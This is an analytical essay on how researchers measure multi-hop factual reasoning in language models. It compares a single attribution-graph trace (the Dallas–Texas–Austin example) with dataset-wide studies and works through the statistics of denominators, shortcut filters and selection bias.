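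Fine-tuned facts raise the opposite concern. Balesni and colleagues gave each bridge entity two single facts and at most one two-hop example, which may be too few to teach composition at all. Their models' failure to combine two invented facts could therefore reflect a general shortage of examples rather than a lack of practice with those second hops. Fine-tuning may also store facts differently from pretraining. They point out that both kinds of training produce the same failure to reverse a fact (a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer from B to A). This suggests some similarity, but it doesn't show that a fact taught in 30 paraphrases becomes as usable as one that appears throughout pretraining.

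## Comparing one selected trace with a dataset percentage

In the controlled experiments, researchers know every fact a model has seen and can test every combination. With pretrained models, they have to choose prompts, a test for the bridge entity and a way to deal with shortcuts, and each team has chosen differently. Lindsey and colleagues report one verified trace and no rate. The dataset studies report rates of about 8%, 40% and 37–64%, but these count different things and divide by different totals, so all of the results, including the trace, could be correct.

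A newer study falls between a single trace and a dataset-wide test. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced 100 prompts like the Dallas one on Gemma-2-2B, 50 about US states and 50 about other countries. They pruned each attribution graph to roughly its 40–80 most influential features and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe the features and sort them into groups. In 97 graphs, one group represented the bridge entity, such as Germany in a question about Munich. Two of the other three graphs contained features for the bridge entity that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, and the third contained none.

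### What each number divides by

| Study | Model | Prompts and how chosen | Answers included | Test for a bridge step | Shortcuts | Reported number divides by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One, picked as an interesting case | Right | Texas features in the graph; swapping them changes the answer | Left in; the graph shows one | No rate reported |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 100 from one template | Right and wrong | A feature group for the state or country | No filter described | All 100 prompts |
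| Yang and colleagues, TwoHopFact | Three LLaMA-2 models | 45,595 from Wikidata, 52 types | Right and wrong, not separated | Description raises recall; more recall raises consistency | Left in | All prompts |
| Yang and colleagues, SOCRATES | 41 models | 7,232 left after filtering | Right and wrong | None in the score | Removes shared documents and guessable queries | Queries with both single facts known |
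| Biran and colleagues | Six open models | 375–1,251 per model, sampled by bridge type | Right and wrong, separately | Patchscopes names the bridge entity | Removes queries answered with words missing | Right answers, or wrong answers |
| Detkov and colleagues | 15 open models | Wikidata chains of popular entities | Right and wrong | None in the score | Removes directly linked items | Chains with every single fact known |
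| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | Small transformer trained from scratch | Invented facts in unseen combinations | Right and wrong | Another state for the same bridge entity keeps the answer right | Excluded by random facts | Test queries of each kind |

Even within one study, the denominator can differ between models. On SOCRATES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet composed 434 queries correctly and GPT-4o composed 438, but Sonnet scored higher (8.4% against 7.6%). These scores imply denominators of about 5,200 queries for Sonnet and 5,800 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o scored lower mainly because it knew both single facts for more queries. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculate a comparative score, using only queries for which all the compared models know both facts.

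Their filter for guessing also affects the score. It drops any two-hop query that a model answers correctly both in full and with the subject deleted. This removes only right answers, so it can only lower the score. For example, a hypothetical model that knows both facts behind 1,000 queries and answers 120 of them correctly would score 12% without the filter. If it could also answer 40 of those 120 with the subject deleted, the filtered score would be 80/960, or 8.3%. The filtered score is better if all 40 were guesses, but too low if the model composed the facts in some of them.

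The choice of test for a bridge step can affect the percentage even more than the choice of denominator. Shi used 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, and Qwen2.5-7B could name the author in every case. When the prompt named the work and ended with "was written by", vocabulary projection at layer 26 ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the facts. When the prompt was about where "the person who wrote" the work died, the author reached the top ten at the bridge position for at most 0.1% of the facts in any layer from 8 to 26.

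By that test, Qwen almost never performs the first hop. Yet it answered 27% of 758 such questions correctly, and 39% when Shi replaced the state at the bridge position with the state the model forms when it reads the author's name. The model may have used shortcuts for the 27%, or it may have represented the author in a form that the projection doesn't detect. The LLaMA-2 study used the same projection but tested only whether the name's score was higher than in an altered prompt, so it could count a name ranked far below the top ten.

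### Right answers with and without a bridge step

A model can answer a two-hop query correctly or incorrectly, with or without a bridge step, which gives four combinations. Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity in both correct and incorrect cases, so their results cover all four. These are the approximate counts for LLaMA 2 7B, calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
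|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity found | 217 | 144 | 361 |
| Bridge entity not found | 171 | 207 | 378 |
| Total | 388 | 351 | 739 |

The Dallas trace is one case from the top left cell. An accuracy count such as SOCRATES or ImplicitHop gives only the totals in the bottom row. The LLaMA-2 study of 45,595 prompts comes closer to giving the totals in the right-hand column, because it looked for signs of both hops whether or not the model's answer was right.

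You can't work out the top left cell, the number of queries with both a right answer and a readable bridge entity, from the totals alone. Separate counts of 388 right answers and 361 readable bridge entities among the 739 queries narrow the overlap only to between 10 and 361. The lower limit is 10 because 388 and 361 add up to 10 more than 739. Finding the true overlap of 217 requires checking for the bridge entity and the right answer on the same queries.

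Biran and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the 217 is not an estimate of how often this combination occurs. If LLaMA 2 7B answered 10% of all such queries correctly, and the bridge entity was readable in 56% of those, about 6% of queries would belong in the top left cell. If it answered 80% correctly, about 45% would.

In Patel and colleagues' study, the graphs for 99 of 100 prompts contained features for the bridge entity, which puts nearly all the prompts in the top row. Gemma still got some of those prompts wrong, so for capitals questions in this model, representing the state or country is evidently not enough to produce the right answer.

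### Why a swap works where a filter would discard the prompt

The SOCRATES corpus filter would very likely discard the Dallas prompt, because a single document that mentions both Dallas and Austin, such as a weather report or a list of Texan cities, would exclude the pair. A limited search found no published count of such documents.

Without this filter, counting correct answers can't distinguish the shortcut from the two-step route, because both produce "Austin".

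Replacing Texas with Georgia at the bridge step distinguishes the two routes, because the shortcut still favours Austin while the two-step route now favours Atlanta. Claude answered Atlanta. This can happen even when the shortcut is present, as long as it is weaker than the altered bridge step.

The test can therefore miss a real bridge step, because a strong enough shortcut would keep "Austin" on top after the swap, just as if the model had no bridge step. A successful swap also doesn't show that a shortcut exists, because a model that relied entirely on Texas would switch to Atlanta too. The evidence for the shortcut comes from the graph, which Lindsey and colleagues compare to a "coherent feedforward loop", a systems biology term for a circuit in which a source promotes a target both directly and through an intermediate.

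Patel and colleagues used a milder intervention on many more prompts. They set the features for the bridge entity to zero or doubled them, without injecting a rival state. Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, whether Gemma had originally been right or wrong. Because they didn't push the features to negative values, their experiment is closer to measuring what the features normally contribute. But a lower probability doesn't mean the answer changed, and the model could use shortcuts on these prompts as easily as on the Dallas one.

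### What a selected success says about frequency

Lindsey and colleagues write in their introduction that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". Their case studies can't show that this happens routinely, because the researchers chose them for what they revealed. In the same paper, they more accurately describe the case studies as existence proofs.

Some invented numbers show how little a selected success says about frequency. Suppose that researchers try 60 two-hop prompts and publish one in which they found a bridge step. If the model uses a bridge step on a share p of such prompts, and the test makes no mistakes, the chance that they have at least one to publish is

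1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰

This probability is about 95% if the true rate is 5%, and almost exactly 100% if the true rate is 80%. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 51%.

If the researchers had instead picked one prompt at random and found a bridge step, the same reader should give the higher rate a probability of 94% (0.80/0.85). The reader sees one successful trace in both cases, and only the way the researchers picked the prompt differs.

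The selected success is evidence against very low rates. The researchers would have had a success to publish only 45% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and never if it were zero. The success is also slightly more informative if the tool cannot read many of the prompts. If it can read only a quarter of them, and whether it can read a prompt is unrelated to whether the model uses a bridge step, the chance of having a success to publish falls to 53% at a true rate of 5% but stays near 100% at 80%. The probability of the higher rate is then 65%, which is still a weak conclusion.

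Publishing all 60 results would remove most of the problem, because readers could then estimate how often the bridge step appears, at about 5% if three traces showed it or about 80% if 48 did. Researchers could make the estimate more credible by listing the prompts before tracing any of them. Lindsey and colleagues say they did not formally preregister their hypotheses, which is normal for exploratory work.

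### When most prompts cannot be traced

Even complete reporting leaves a wide range if the tool can't read most prompts. Suppose that researchers can trace a quarter of a set of two-hop prompts, and that 80% of the readable traces contain a bridge step. The 80% is invented, and the quarter borrows Lindsey and colleagues' rough figure for prompts of every kind. If t is the share that researchers can trace and s is the share of those with a bridge step, the true rate for the whole set lies between two limits:

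lowest: t × s = 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%

highest: t × s + (1 − t) = 20% + 75% = 95%

The lower limit assumes that none of the unreadable prompts involve a bridge step, and the upper limit assumes that they all do. The gap between the limits equals the unreadable share, so tracing ten times as many prompts with the same tool would not narrow it, but a tool that could read a larger share of them would. If researchers could trace 90% of the prompts and still found a bridge step in 80% of those, the limits would be 72% and 82%.

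The 80% rate may not hold for all the prompts, because the unreadable ones probably involve more obscure facts.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. For a random sample of n readable traces, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 100 traces, the margin is at most about 10 percentage points, when s is 50%, and about 8 points when s is 80%. Quadrupling the sample halves the margin. These margins apply only to prompts that the tool can read, so uncertainty about the other prompts would be additional.

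If a quarter of prompts give readable traces, researchers would have to try about 400 prompts to get 100 readable traces. Doing this by hand would take 400–800 hours, at one to two hours per prompt. Patel and colleagues put the cost of their automatic annotation at about five cents per heavily pruned graph, which would be about $20 for 400.

Patel and colleagues found features for the bridge entity in 99 of their own 100 prompts, so unreadable graphs are hardly a problem there. This is the most systematic trace of two-hop prompts found in a limited search, and it makes it unlikely that the Texas step is specific to Dallas. But the prompts all use a single template about capitals rather than being a random sample of two-hop questions, and Patel and colleagues call the task relatively simple.

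Patel and colleagues' test may also overcount matches. GPT-5 mini named the groups with the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers in its input, which could have made it more likely to use the name of the state or country. In some questions, the bridge entity and the answer also have overlapping names. For Cancún, they are Mexico and Mexico City, so a group about the answer could look like one about the bridge. Patel and colleagues checked the matches by hand and removed false ones, but this case would be hard for anyone to judge.

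### Whether a verified mechanism generalises

The arithmetic treats each prompt as a separate draw, which is too pessimistic if prompts share mechanisms. A model uses the same parameters on every prompt, and storing a separate procedure for each city would be wasteful. In the Dallas swaps, the later layers produced the capitals of five different places, so they must contain more than a rule for one prompt. It is therefore reasonable to expect a mechanism found in one trace to work on other prompts, even if the traced prompt was the easiest to trace.

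Work on other models supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora and colleagues, who also developed ADAG, traced a version of the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. They hand-picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. The researchers already knew the six groups when they chose the neurons, so the match is not fully independent.

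Their test across 50 capitals questions is more convincing. They took the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group and varied its strength on every question. In most cases, varying this one neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model evidently reuses the neuron across many states, and the state is often the next most likely answer when the push towards a capital weakens.

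Models also reuse features and components in tasks unrelated to two-hop questions. Lindsey and colleagues found that features involved in addition are also active in very different contexts that require adding numbers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes evidence that different circuits share components, such as the attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence.

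However, the same review reports that methods for finding circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make a circuit fail), so a circuit that looks right on one set of prompts may not explain the model's behaviour on another. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, warns that many interpretability findings come from small sets of examples or qualitative judgments, which creates a risk of cherry-picking and of interpretations that fit only the inputs studied. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that researchers who rely on unstable single estimates can become too confident about a model's internal mechanisms.

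*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives some support to both sides. It re-examines a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On new kinds of prompt, the model reused every component of the circuit and only added some input connections. But the circuit also worked on prompts where the algorithm researchers had attributed to it should have failed, and the paper traced this to an additional mechanism. The components therefore generalised further than the original explanation of how they worked. Similarly, Texas features could be active on every question about a Texan city but contribute different amounts to the answer each time.

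Generalising to other models also requires deciding what counts as the same mechanism. Trott compared nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models, with each run starting from a different random point. In all of them, attention heads that attend to the preceding token emerged after roughly the same amount of training, but their positions in the network varied more. Trott treats a shared function as the minimal standard for calling two circuits the same. By that standard, finding a usable Texas step in both Claude and Llama is evidence of a shared mechanism, even if the step occurs in different layers. However, attending to the preceding token is much simpler and more widely useful than chaining two facts.

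The argument from reuse is strongest for other questions about capitals, and most of the supporting evidence comes from such questions. The swaps showed that Claude can use its representation of a place to find that place's capital, and a model that can do this for Georgia will probably do it for Ohio. They did not test whether a model can use its representation of a year to find that year's Nobel Prize winner, which may depend on entirely different parts of the network. The large gap between country and year questions in SOCRATES suggests that success with one kind of bridge entity does not reliably predict success with another.

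Testing this would require tracing randomly chosen prompts from many kinds of fact, not just more cities. Combining many single-prompt graphs into a more global picture is an open problem, according to a multi-organisation review summarised in the LessWrong post *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*. The post introduces a tool that searches attribution graphs for small recurring patterns. If the tool can reliably detect the feedforward loop found in the Dallas graph, researchers could count how often a direct route accompanies a longer one. They would still need to identify the bridge entity in each loop and intervene on it, because the shape of a graph does not show which facts the model combined.
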